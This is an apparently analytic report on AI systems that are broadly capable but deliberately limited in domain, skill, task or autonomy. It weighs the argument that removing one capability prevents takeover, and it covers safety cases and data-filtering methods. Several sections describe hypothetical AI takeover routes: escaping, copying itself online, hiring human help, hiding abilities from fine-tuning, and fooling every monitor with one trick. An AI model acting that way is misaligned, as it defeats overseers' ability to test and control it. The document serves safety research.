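# General but Bounded AI: The Risks of Systems Limited in Domain, Task or Autonomy

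## What it means for an AI system to be general but bounded

A general but bounded AI system can do many kinds of cognitive work, but its developers or users deliberately limit it. They may limit which subjects it knows, how well it performs, what goals it pursues, or what it may do before a person has to decide. One example is a chatbot that can write code, translate and discuss medicine but cannot send email or spend money. Another is a research assistant whose developers kept virology out of its training data.

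General but bounded AI falls between two older categories. Narrow AI, such as a chess program, does one task or a small family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude are somewhere in the middle. Developers train them largely to predict text, but predicting text well takes so many different abilities that the result is surprisingly general, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human*.

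Some people who fear advanced AI see an opportunity in systems that are general but bounded. If the worst dangers require several abilities at once, a system that lacks one of them might provide much of the benefit with less of the danger. Assessing this idea requires knowing which ability is missing and which danger its absence is meant to prevent.

### Three properties and three routes to catastrophe

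Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do or learn to do, skill is how well it does each one, and autonomy is how far it acts without human input or oversight. Autonomy comes in degrees. A passive system supplies information and leaves the user to act, while an agent takes actions itself, over several steps, in pursuit of a goal.

Aguirre argues that the range of a general AI system's behavior is unpredictable. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but its range of behavior is known. GPT-4, by contrast, acquired abilities that its trainers neither intended nor foresaw. A developer who wants to keep a general system from doing something therefore starts without a complete list of what it can do.

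The three routes to catastrophe differ in what causes the harm. In loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. In structural risk, many AI systems together change institutions and incentives, causing harm that no single system or user intends. These routes correspond roughly to the malfunctions (of which loss of control is the gravest kind), malicious use and systemic risks in *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.

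The routes overlap in some cases. METR uses "loss of control" for everything from systems that actively undermine their overseers to people who passively give up oversight. If a bank stops reviewing its AI's lending decisions because the reviews never find anything wrong, it has taken a small step toward the passive kind. If every bank does the same, the problem is also structural.

### Full AGI as an overlap

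Aguirre's scheme is a diagram of three overlapping circles for high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. By intelligence he means competence at cognitive tasks, which this report calls "skill". Full AGI is the region where all three circles meet, and he reads the initials as "autonomous general intelligence" to emphasize this.

He built the scheme because he finds "human-level AI" close to useless as a definition. People differ enormously in how well they do any given kind of work, so there is no single human level. Abilities also vary independently, and an AI system may be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at abstract reasoning. His own threshold for full AGI is so high that no individual human would meet it. A system must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and must also be able to learn new skills and apply them in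 new fields.

Aguirre considers systems with only one of the three properties the least troublesome. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general but weak. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is extremely skilled at one game and easy to control. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but need much more careful management, and he reserves the strictest legal liability for systems with all three. He doesn't claim that systems without all three are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can hurt someone but isn't dangerous in the way a pet tiger is.

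The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, reproduced the diagram and worked through three examples. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in that domain but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawn mower has a lot of autonomy but little intelligence or generality. Both are easy to control. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would combine autonomy with intelligence, but the agenda rates its loss-of-control risk as negligible because its generality is low.

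A self-driving car with negligible loss-of-control risk can still be dangerous. A software fault shared by a million cars could kill a great many people without any car resisting correction, and so could an attacker who gained access to the fleet. The car also might not stay narrow. Aguirre calls driving only "nominally" a narrow task, because a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world before it is reliable enough for a job where errors kill. A manufacturer trying to prevent the last few rare accidents might well add a general-purpose model to interpret a flooded underpass or a crowd leaving a stadium. The example was reassuring because the car had low generality, which would then need to be checked for each car model.

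This is an example of a broader difficulty. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing very hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. He suspects it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. If he's right, keeping systems outside the central overlap will get harder as AI improves, which the diagram doesn't show.

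It is also more informative about loss of control than about misuse. A malicious person can supply whatever a system lacks by choosing the goal and carrying out the physical steps. Aguirre allows for this, and would put an expert virology system under closer regulatory scrutiny even if it were narrow and passive.

### Whether autonomy belongs in the definition

Some definitions of AGI leave out autonomy. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, sorts systems on a grid by performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance runs from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, which outperforms every human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces part of the grid. At Level 4, "Virtuoso", a system performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The framework listed AlphaGo and the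 chess computer Deep Blue as narrow systems at this level, but no general ones. It classed the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", meaning that they were broad in range but performed below the median skilled human in most domains.

The framework gives autonomy its own set of levels, and Morris and colleagues discuss it, along with risk, as a matter of deployment. Treating autonomy separately changes what counts as bounded. Suppose an oracle, a system intended only to answer questions, answers nearly every question better than any expert. It would be in the top row of the general column on the DeepMind grid, but outside full AGI in Aguirre's diagram because it does not act. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* has the same position as Aguirre on this point, as does OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most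 economically valuable work.

The grid seems the better guide to how companies build products. A developer can offer the same trained network as a chat window one day and as an agent with a browser and a company credit card the next. If autonomy is a deployment choice, people can restrict it without retraining the network, but they can lift the restriction just as easily.

Both schemes tend to give a system a single position for skill, but real systems are better at some abilities than others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this unevenness. It defines AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, which is a far lower bar than Aguirre's. It divides cognition into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which is based on a century of statistical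 work on ability tests. Each ability is worth ten points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
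| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals that attracted attention. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged".

Other researchers questioned adding up the scores. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a plain average can hide the complete absence of one ability behind exceptional strength in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) describes a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns it nine points toward AGI, but Reynolds asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next is generally intelligent. The choice of formula can determine the result. If the ten scores were combined using a geometric mean, a single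 zero would make the total zero, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 would tie.

The ten abilities include planning, as part of reasoning, but not acting on one's own. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, notes this exclusion and adds that the definition leaves open whether performing when prompted is enough. So a completely passive system could in principle score 100. Google DeepMind has since taken a similar approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the earlier levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

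A bound is a limit that somebody states, imposes and intends to maintain, which makes it different from the gaps in the table. Nobody designed GPT-4 to score zero on reasoning as a safety measure, and its successor scored seven. Accidental weaknesses may well make a system safer while they last, but developers are working to remove them.

### Four bounds

A developer might impose four kinds of limit on a broadly capable system. A domain bound restricts the subjects in which the system has knowledge or skill. A skill cap restricts how well it performs, for example to human level. A task bound restricts its goal to one it can complete with finite effort, time and resources. An autonomy bound restricts what it may do without a human decision, including which tools and accounts it can reach.

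The *Singapore Consensus* lists similar research directions, one for each circle of the diagram: systems with minimal agency, systems whose developers have removed risky domains, and systems of limited intelligence. The diagram has no circle for task bounds, though a system could be autonomous, general and highly skilled and still have only a small task to complete.

A general AI system can be bounded in what it can do, what it tries to do or what it is allowed to do. Suppose a drug company uses such a system to plan experiments and worries that the system might order a dangerous compound. A domain bound would keep the system from knowing enough toxicology to pick the compound. A skill cap would let it know some toxicology, but no more than a competent graduate. A task bound would give it the goal of producing one ranked list of twenty experiments by Friday, which doesn't call for ordering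 anything. An autonomy bound would require a human chemist's signature for any purchase, even if the system knew exactly what to order and had reason to order it.

These limits fail in different ways and require different checks. Evaluators test what a system can do, but their tests may not bring out all its abilities. To check what it is allowed to do, an engineer can read through its permissions and then look for routes the permissions fail to block. What it tries to do is the hardest to establish. A user usually supplies the goal, but Aguirre warns that a system may also form goals only indirectly connected to its training objective. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that researchers cannot inspect goals directly, and that the behavior of AI systems is only sometimes consistent with coherent principles. It is easy to verify that a system has written instructions to finish a small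 task, but whether it is pursuing only that task depends on its internals, for which the evidence is much thinner.

A system can also combine different bounds. Aguirre imagines a developer with a fixed amount of computation who uses half for general training and half for training on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would have near-human general intelligence and superhuman ability in its specialty, so its skill would be capped in nearly every area except the one where its owner wants results.

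### The model and the system around it

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the model together with its tools, its permissions, its human overseers and any other models involved. Engineers add tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and write scaffolding, ordinary software that passes outputs from one step to the next and lets one copy of a model check another's work.

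These additions change what the whole system can do. For example, the table above shows a zero for memory storage, but Reynolds observes that many models rely on very long inputs or on retrieval from an outside store to "fake persistence". The network has learned nothing new, but a user whose assistant remembers her project the next day may not care where the memory is stored. Its location does matter to anyone who relied on forgetfulness as a safeguard, because an engineer can add a database in an afternoon.

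Limits can be in the model or around it. For example, a language model might know a lot about biological weapons but have a separate filter that blocks questions on the subject. The model itself has no domain bound, though the system appears to have one from the outside as long as the filter works and stays attached. The *Singapore Consensus* uses this same example to show that the line between designing a system and controlling it afterward depends on what one counts as part of the system. Whether the limit is in the model or around it may make little difference while a company keeps the model on its own servers. It matters when someone steals the model or the company publishes it, because the filter doesn't go with it.

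A claim that an AI is bounded should specify whether it refers to the whole product or the model inside it. The product could be bounded even if the model is not. A harmless model may also become part of a system with abilities that none of its components has.

### Hard cases

An insurance company might tell a fully general model to discuss only insurance. The product seems narrow to customers, but the model can still answer questions about chemistry, law and programming, so it has no domain bound. It doesn't really have a task bound either, because answering whatever customers ask is a job with no defined end. The company has only an instruction, which works to the extent that the model follows it. That is weak protection, because according to the *Singapore Consensus* in 2025, attackers still routinely got around the safeguards of modern AI systems. If the chatbot also lacks access to customer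 accounts and payments, it has an autonomy bound, which probably does more for safety than the instruction.

A biology model that only predicts protein structures from sequences cannot converse or write a phishing email, however it is prompted, because its limits are in the network itself. Calling it "general but bounded" would stretch the term, since it is narrow AI and never had any generality to bound. Its narrowness also doesn't determine how safe it is. The loss-of-control risk is very low for such a model, but the misuse risk depends on what a biologist could do with the output, which varies greatly from one biological model to another.

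A system may be competent at any task that takes an hour but not at tasks that take a month. In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t. A one-hour AGI could draft a contract clause or fix an ordinary software bug better than most specialists given an hour, but might still be hopeless at running a clinical trial.

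The difference arises partly because errors compound over many steps. Aguirre points out that a system must be about 97% reliable at each step to complete a 20-step task correctly half the time. At the same reliability, it would complete a 200-step task correctly about 0.2% of the time, assuming that it never notices and repairs its mistakes. Long projects also require remembering what happened in the first week, and the ability profiles show a score of zero for that kind of memory.

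METR's time horizons are the closest thing to a measurement of t. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This result does not make the model a 16-hour AGI, because METR's tasks come largely from software work, while Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks. Succeeding half the time is also a lower standard than beating most experts, which Ngo's definition requires.

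Whether a system limited to hour-long tasks counts as AGI depends on the definition. It doesn't qualify under METR's, which requires AI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that take months. It might come close under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because most of their tests are short. Under both definitions, a short horizon is a gap in the sense of the previous pages, not a bound, unless a developer deliberately keeps it short. METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, in a table it later adjusted by up to 20% for recent models. Anyone who relied on AI's inability to work through a whole day as a safety feature would have lost that protection in less than a year.

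People sometimes use the phrase "narrow AGI" for cases like these, but it has no settled meaning. It could refer to the general model confined to insurance, the system that is general for an hour, or a broad system with exceptional skill in one field. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* gives the last of these a clearer name, "specialized generalist", meaning a system that surpasses human experts in at least one task and keeps its general abilities. The risks of such a system would be quite unlike those of the insurance chatbot, so it is more useful to say which of the four bounds a system has, and whether the bound is in the model or in the software around it, than to call it "narrow AGI".

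## Why limits should reduce risk: the argument from missing capabilities

The usual case for bounding a general AI system starts from the difficulty of a takeover. An AI system would have to do several quite different things well to take control from people, and if it couldn't do one of them, the attempt would fail. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To take control from people, an AI system needs several capabilities together: planning, deception, hacking, persuasion and the ability to act in the world.
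2. A bounded system lacks at least one of these capabilities.
3. It can't get the missing capability from anywhere else.
4. Therefore, a bounded system can't take control from people.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it covers only AI systems that seize control, not people who use AI to do harm or institutions that gradually come to depend on it. The weaker claim that limits only make a takeover much less likely is easier to defend, and that reduction in risk would still be very valuable.

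### Whether a takeover needs every capability

The list of capabilities goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarizes them:

- Intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
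- Social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- Hacking, for stealing money and hardware, and also for escaping
- Technology research, for creating military force and surveillance
- Economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for a takeover

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization, so being the best hacker in the world would not be enough.

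These powers would be especially useful, but they aren't requirements. In Bostrom's own takeover scenario, researchers build an AI that is good at improving itself, which is the first power on the list. It may then develop whichever superpowers it lacks before it starts preparing in secret, so an AI that began with only the first power might end up with all six.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on systems that combine three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, or making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which requires a model good enough to represent what would follow from gaining power over people.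 AlphaGo, for example, plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith's argument requires all three properties, so it doesn't cover a system that can't plan. It might still cover a system that can't hack, because it requires only "some set" of powerful tasks, and persuasion or science could take the place of hacking. He deliberately sets the threshold low, so some systems that meet it might not be very threatening.

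Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, states the objection to the first premise explicitly. He asks readers to imagine an AI that has only the abilities needed for a takeover, which he calls "crucial capabilities". It might be poor at most things and would not count as superintelligent, but it would be just as dangerous. His examples of crucial capabilities are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects there are others, including some that nobody has thought of. How much of each an AI would need depends on the world around it. For example, a given level of skill with pathogens is more dangerous where defenses against disease are poor.

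Removing one capability may not eliminate the risk if a system can use another instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a takeover requires planning plus either hacking or persuasion, and that a system has a 0.5 chance of being good enough at each of the three, independently of the others. It has a 0.75 chance of being good enough at at least one of hacking and persuasion, so its chance of having a workable combination is 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. If its developer removes all hacking ability, that chance falls by a third, to 0.25, because the system may still be able to use persuasion.

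So the first premise is more plausible for broad abilities than for particular skills, since almost any route to a takeover would use a broad ability such as planning. A developer who removes one skill needs to know that no other skill could replace it.

A system that can't succeed at a takeover might still attempt one. Sotala points out that an AI with slim chances might act anyway if it expected a rival AI to act first and leave it with no chance. He introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million or more deaths, but not enough to rule the world. Removing a capability could turn a successful takeover into a failed one, which would be much better but could still kill many people.

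### Carlsmith on specialized systems

Carlsmith considers specialization as a way to make AI systems safer, even those that plan and are strategically aware. He gives the example of a system that is skilled at a particular kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. Such a system seems much less dangerous than one with all of these skills, but about as useful for curing cancer.

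He gives several reasons for expecting limited systems to be safer. People can more easily anticipate and correct the behavior of a less capable system. Such a system would also find it harder to gain, keep and use power, so it would have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what they give it. This incentive applies even if the system's goals are bad.

Specialization also has practical advantages, since engineers can optimize a specialized system more heavily for its job. Carlsmith borrows the example of an iPhone, whose flashlight, camera and speakers are all worse than the best separate devices. Human economies reward division of labor, and developers will probably be able to tailor an AI to a task far more closely than an employer can tailor a person.

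The iPhone is an equally good example for general systems, because people carry one instead of several separate devices. Carlsmith thinks general systems may be cheaper to create and store, and better at coping when a task changes. A factory owner who redesigns a product would prefer not to buy new robots. Someone who wants help with email, scheduling and travel would probably prefer one assistant to three that have to coordinate.

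Training methods may also favor generality. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict all kinds of text and only later adapted it to specific tasks such as coding. Some tasks may require this approach. For example, developers probably couldn't collect enough examples of good railway systems to train a model on railway design alone, so they might have to start with a model that has already learned a great deal about other subjects.

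Carlsmith doesn't think specialization makes a system safe. A specialist in hacking could copy itself across many computers, a specialist in science could design a new virus, and a specialist in manipulation could swing an election. His reassuring example of an AI cancer researcher is therefore slightly awkward, because the system's safety depends on which kind of science it can do.

Carlsmith also expects strong incentives to scale up the most advanced systems, so any safety strategy that depends on limited capability may become obsolete as they improve. Limited systems might still be useful in the meantime if researchers used them to find a strategy that works for stronger ones. But he warns that the limited systems might not produce an adequate plan either, and the researchers would then be tempted to build a more capable system and ask it instead.

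I would not treat these considerations as equally weighty.

The advantages of generality may discourage companies from building specialized systems. The hacker and the virus designer are a harder problem for the argument from missing capabilities, because they suggest that specialized systems could be dangerous if built.

### Showing that a capability is missing

The second premise is that a bounded system actually lacks some capability. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer might try to show this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a particular setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which claims that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed.

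A developer making an inability argument has to support six claims:

1. A red team, whose members try to think like attackers, has identified strategies that the AI or its users could follow to cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team has designed "proxy tasks", which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. A system that fails them should be unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is extra training aimed at getting it to succeed.
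4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies to compete with real attackers and with the AI itself.

One strategy Clymer and colleagues consider is for an AI to survive on the internet, earn money and copy itself until it has substantial funds. Their proxy task is to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. If a system can't open the account even after training on human demonstrations, it probably can't run a business in secret.

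How likely the conclusion is depends heavily on the fourth claim. There might be too few demonstrations, or they might teach one method when the system could have succeeded by another. The training might also go wrong, and a sufficiently advanced system might even resist it to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability.

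Their remedy is a margin of safety. Developers also test easier versions of the dangerous task, and if the system can do only the easiest ones, small errors in the testing matter less. The margin also covers the possibility that better scaffolding could make the same model more capable after testing.

Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong evidence, but weak in "scalability", or how well they apply to more powerful systems. An AI able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough to copy itself across the internet. As systems improve, the gap between what they can do and what would make them dangerous shrinks, and they may also get better at deliberately failing tests.

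Bounding is meant to ensure that the inability argument still holds past this point, by limiting one dangerous ability while the others improve. This can work only if the dangerous ability can be separated from the useful ones. Earning money online seems hard to separate, since it consists almost entirely of ordinary office skills.

When inability arguments fail, developers can instead argue that the restrictions around a system prevent it from causing a catastrophe. An autonomy bound supports this kind of control argument, which depends on nobody stealing the model and running it without the restrictions. Clymer and colleagues also class unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, as a control measure, and say that developers should keep checking that the model hasn't reacquired the knowledge. A domain bound therefore supports a full inability argument only if it would hold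 even when someone tried to train the knowledge back in.

### Getting the missing capability elsewhere

Suppose a developer has shown that a system can't hack. The third premise is that the system can't make up for this, and the substitution objection is that it can. There are several ways to substitute for a missing capability.

The system might learn the missing ability. Carlsmith notes that it is easier to prevent new abilities when the numbers inside the model stay fixed, but users may want systems that remember past events and learn on the job. The system might also use one ability to get another. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 8* suggested that an AI with extraordinary powers of persuasion could get human AI researchers to help it, and that an AI good at hacking or business could raise money to get their help. Other AI systems might also help it.

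People might also give an AI what it lacks. Sotala lists reasons an AI's creators might release it voluntarily, including commercial pressure, criminal aims, ethical beliefs and confidence that it is safe. The AI would not need the ability to escape in these cases.

However, buying a missing ability takes time and leaves traces. If an AI has to hire a hacker, the hacker could report it. In the same reading group, one participant worried about an AI that could only trade shares but did it so well that it gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that governments would shut the stock markets before they tolerated that, but that may be too confident.

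A second set of invented numbers illustrates how much substitution matters. Suppose a takeover requires planning, hacking, persuasion and the ability to act, and a system has an independent 0.5 chance of being good enough at each. These numbers concern whether the system could take over, not whether it would try.

- With no bound, the chance that it has all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.
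- If the developer removes hacking and the system can't replace it, the chance is 0.
- If the system can get hacking elsewhere with a probability of 0.4, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05.

A bound that seemed to eliminate the risk has reduced it by only a fifth.

This comparison slightly understates the bound's effect, because an unbounded system that turned out to be bad at hacking could also look for help. Its chance of being able to hack, on its own or with help, would be 0.7, which raises the risk without the bound to 0.0875. The bound then reduces the risk by about 43%, which is much more than a fifth but still far less than the argument implied.

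### If the capabilities are correlated

The calculation treats the four capabilities as independent, but they probably aren't. The same general training may improve planning, persuasion and hacking together. In the extreme case, a system has either all four capabilities or none, with equal probability. The chance of a dangerous system is then 0.5, eight times the original figure.

In this case, removing hacking does more good if the chance of replacing it stays at 0.4. The risk then falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a reduction of 60%. But a system that excels at planning, persuasion and acting would also be good at finding a replacement. If its chance of finding one is 0.9, the risk falls only to 0.45, a reduction of 10%.

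Correlation also makes the bound harder to impose, because the developer has to suppress one ability while training raises it along with the rest. And it affects how to interpret tests. If abilities normally rise together, a system that fails a hacking test is probably weak at planning too. That inference no longer works once a developer has removed the ability to hack, since the system may fail the test and still be an excellent planner.

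Safeguard failures can also be correlated. Clymer and colleagues discuss an arrangement in which an AI agent and the models monitoring it would all have to misbehave to cause a catastrophe. Their failures will rarely coincide if they are independent, but the models might coordinate, or the agent might find one trick that fools every monitor. Multiplying the monitors' individual failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail together.

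Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe an autonomous system's potential for large effects as depending on five factors: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence over time and strategic competence. They deliberately leave the formula unspecified and warn against multiplying the factors. Multiplication would make the result zero whenever any one factor was zero, which is the missing-capability argument in mathematical form. They don't assume that a missing factor rules out large effects, because a single action can have lasting consequences even if the system doesn't persist, and people or connected systems can provide access that the AI lacks.

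### What each bound should achieve

The argument so far concerns takeover, but people propose bounds for other reasons too. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide AI risks into categories much like the three routes to catastrophe, but caution that most real cases will combine them. The table shows what each bound should achieve against each route if it works as intended.

| Route | Domain bound | Skill cap | Task bound | Autonomy bound |
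|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Removes knowledge that a takeover would require | Keeps the system's plans and deceptions simple enough for people to detect | Removes most of the reason to gather power or resist being switched off | Prevents the system from acting on a bad plan without a person's approval |
| Misuse | Denies users expertise in a dangerous subject | Limits the help to what a human of similar skill could give | Blocks harmful projects only if the developer, not the user, sets the task | Makes users carry out the steps themselves, but still gives them information |
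| Structural risk | Keeps AI out of some kinds of work | Leaves people able to do the work and check the results | Discourages institutions from handing over open-ended responsibilities | Keeps decisions with people, if they really make them |

The bounds also depend on one another, since an autonomy bound is more secure when the system lacks the skills to get around it. Carlsmith compares controlling an AI's options to hiring a contractor, Bob, without giving him access to the company bank account. The restriction works because Bob isn't good at hacking. If he were, he might get into the account without his employer noticing.

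### Why misuse is different

To take over, an AI must have everything it needs or obtain it elsewhere. In misuse, a person is already there and willing to help, so the AI only has to contribute what that person lacks.

In the invented example with four independent capabilities, suppose a malicious user supplies the planning and the ability to act. The AI then needs only hacking and persuasion, and the chance that it has both is 0.25, four times the original figure. Limiting the AI's autonomy would leave the chance at 0.25, because the user doesn't need the AI to act. Removing the AI's hacking ability would lower the chance only to 0.2 if the user had a 0.4 probability of finding that skill elsewhere.

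A human accomplice works slowly, can direct only so many systems at once and may get caught, so an autonomy bound can reduce the scale of some attacks, such as fraud against thousands of victims. It does little about a single attack that depends on rare knowledge. Grey and Segerie worry that AI will let one motivated person do what once took a team of experts. That would also remove a safeguard, since any member of a team might refuse to continue or go to the police.

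People can also give an AI autonomy without any bad intentions. Sotala describes an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The employees still approve every decision, so the limit on the AI's autonomy formally remains in place, but the AI is effectively running the company.

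## Limiting the domain: can a general system be kept ignorant of one subject?

A domain bound keeps an otherwise knowledgeable system ignorant of one subject, such as virology. The knowledge must be missing from the network itself, so training the model to refuse questions about the subject or blocking its answers isn't enough.

A developer can remove a subject from the training data, confine it to one part of the network and delete that part, or train a finished model to forget it. Experiments suggest that the first two methods work fairly well for facts, at least in small models. It is much less clear that any of the three works for skills such as hacking, which depends on the same abilities as ordinary programming.

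### Filtering whole documents

A language model begins as a network whose weights are random numbers. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. A model learns about viruses largely by learning to predict sentences about viruses. If a developer removes those sentences from the text, the model has far less opportunity to learn about them.

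The hard part is finding them, because a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter that works in steps:

1. A language model goes through 24,453 documents related to biological threats and lists their key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. It accepts documents with fewer than two of them, which make up about 92% of the total.
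3. A small classifier, which has learned from examples that experts labeled, reads the remaining documents and rejects those it scores as too close to the dangerous subject.

The classifier added less than 1% to the computation of training. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

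They tested the models on harmless questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. So they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second version that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than an unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models treated with the strongest unlearning method. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

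The filter also discarded a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put its precision at 44%, so more than half of the documents it rejected weren't about the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately chosen to remove too much rather than too little. They expect better classifiers to discard less harmless text, but concede that removing so much may affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

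### Filtering individual tokens

A long article on farming may contain one paragraph about a dangerous pathogen. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep that paragraph or discard the article. A model can learn from even a small amount of such text. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from French sentences quoted in a few of its English training documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so as a proxy they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. They first used another model's internal features to mark the medical words and phrases in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier to mark the rest. In one version of the experiment, the model could read the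 medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

The placeholder version had the larger effect. With it, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data would have with about 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from two medical exams, and one generated an answer describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

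Scores in biology fell slightly, while those in other sciences and the humanities didn't. The size of the loss depends on how aggressive the filter is. Rathi and Radford tried settings that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and the more aggressive ones made the models worse at everything.

Rathi and Radford found that a model ignorant of medicine can be better at learning to refuse medical questions, although a developer might worry that it wouldn't recognize the dangerous ones. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary questions. They suspect that it only had to learn to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material. The model from document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. None of the filtered models were good at telling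 one medical specialty from another, so a developer couldn't easily have such a model discuss neurology but refuse infectious disease.

Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. This is encouraging, but the largest model in the experiment was tiny compared with the best commercial ones. Rathi and Radford say the trend could reverse at some point, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. When the classifier was already fairly accurate, even a small increase in its error rate made filtering much less effective.

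### Confining a subject to part of the network

A developer can let the model learn a subject in a part of the network that is easy to remove, instead of keeping the subject out of the training data. After each batch of text, the training algorithm computes a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block parts of the gradient depending on the text, so that developers can control which part of the network learns from which data.

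Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights that they trained on the English Wikipedia. About 3.7% of the text was biology. The procedure was as follows:

1. They reserved a small part of every layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.
2. When an article carried a biology label, the algorithm changed only the reserved weights.
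3. For a tenth of the other articles, it switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.
4. For all remaining articles, it trained the whole network in the usual way.
5. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

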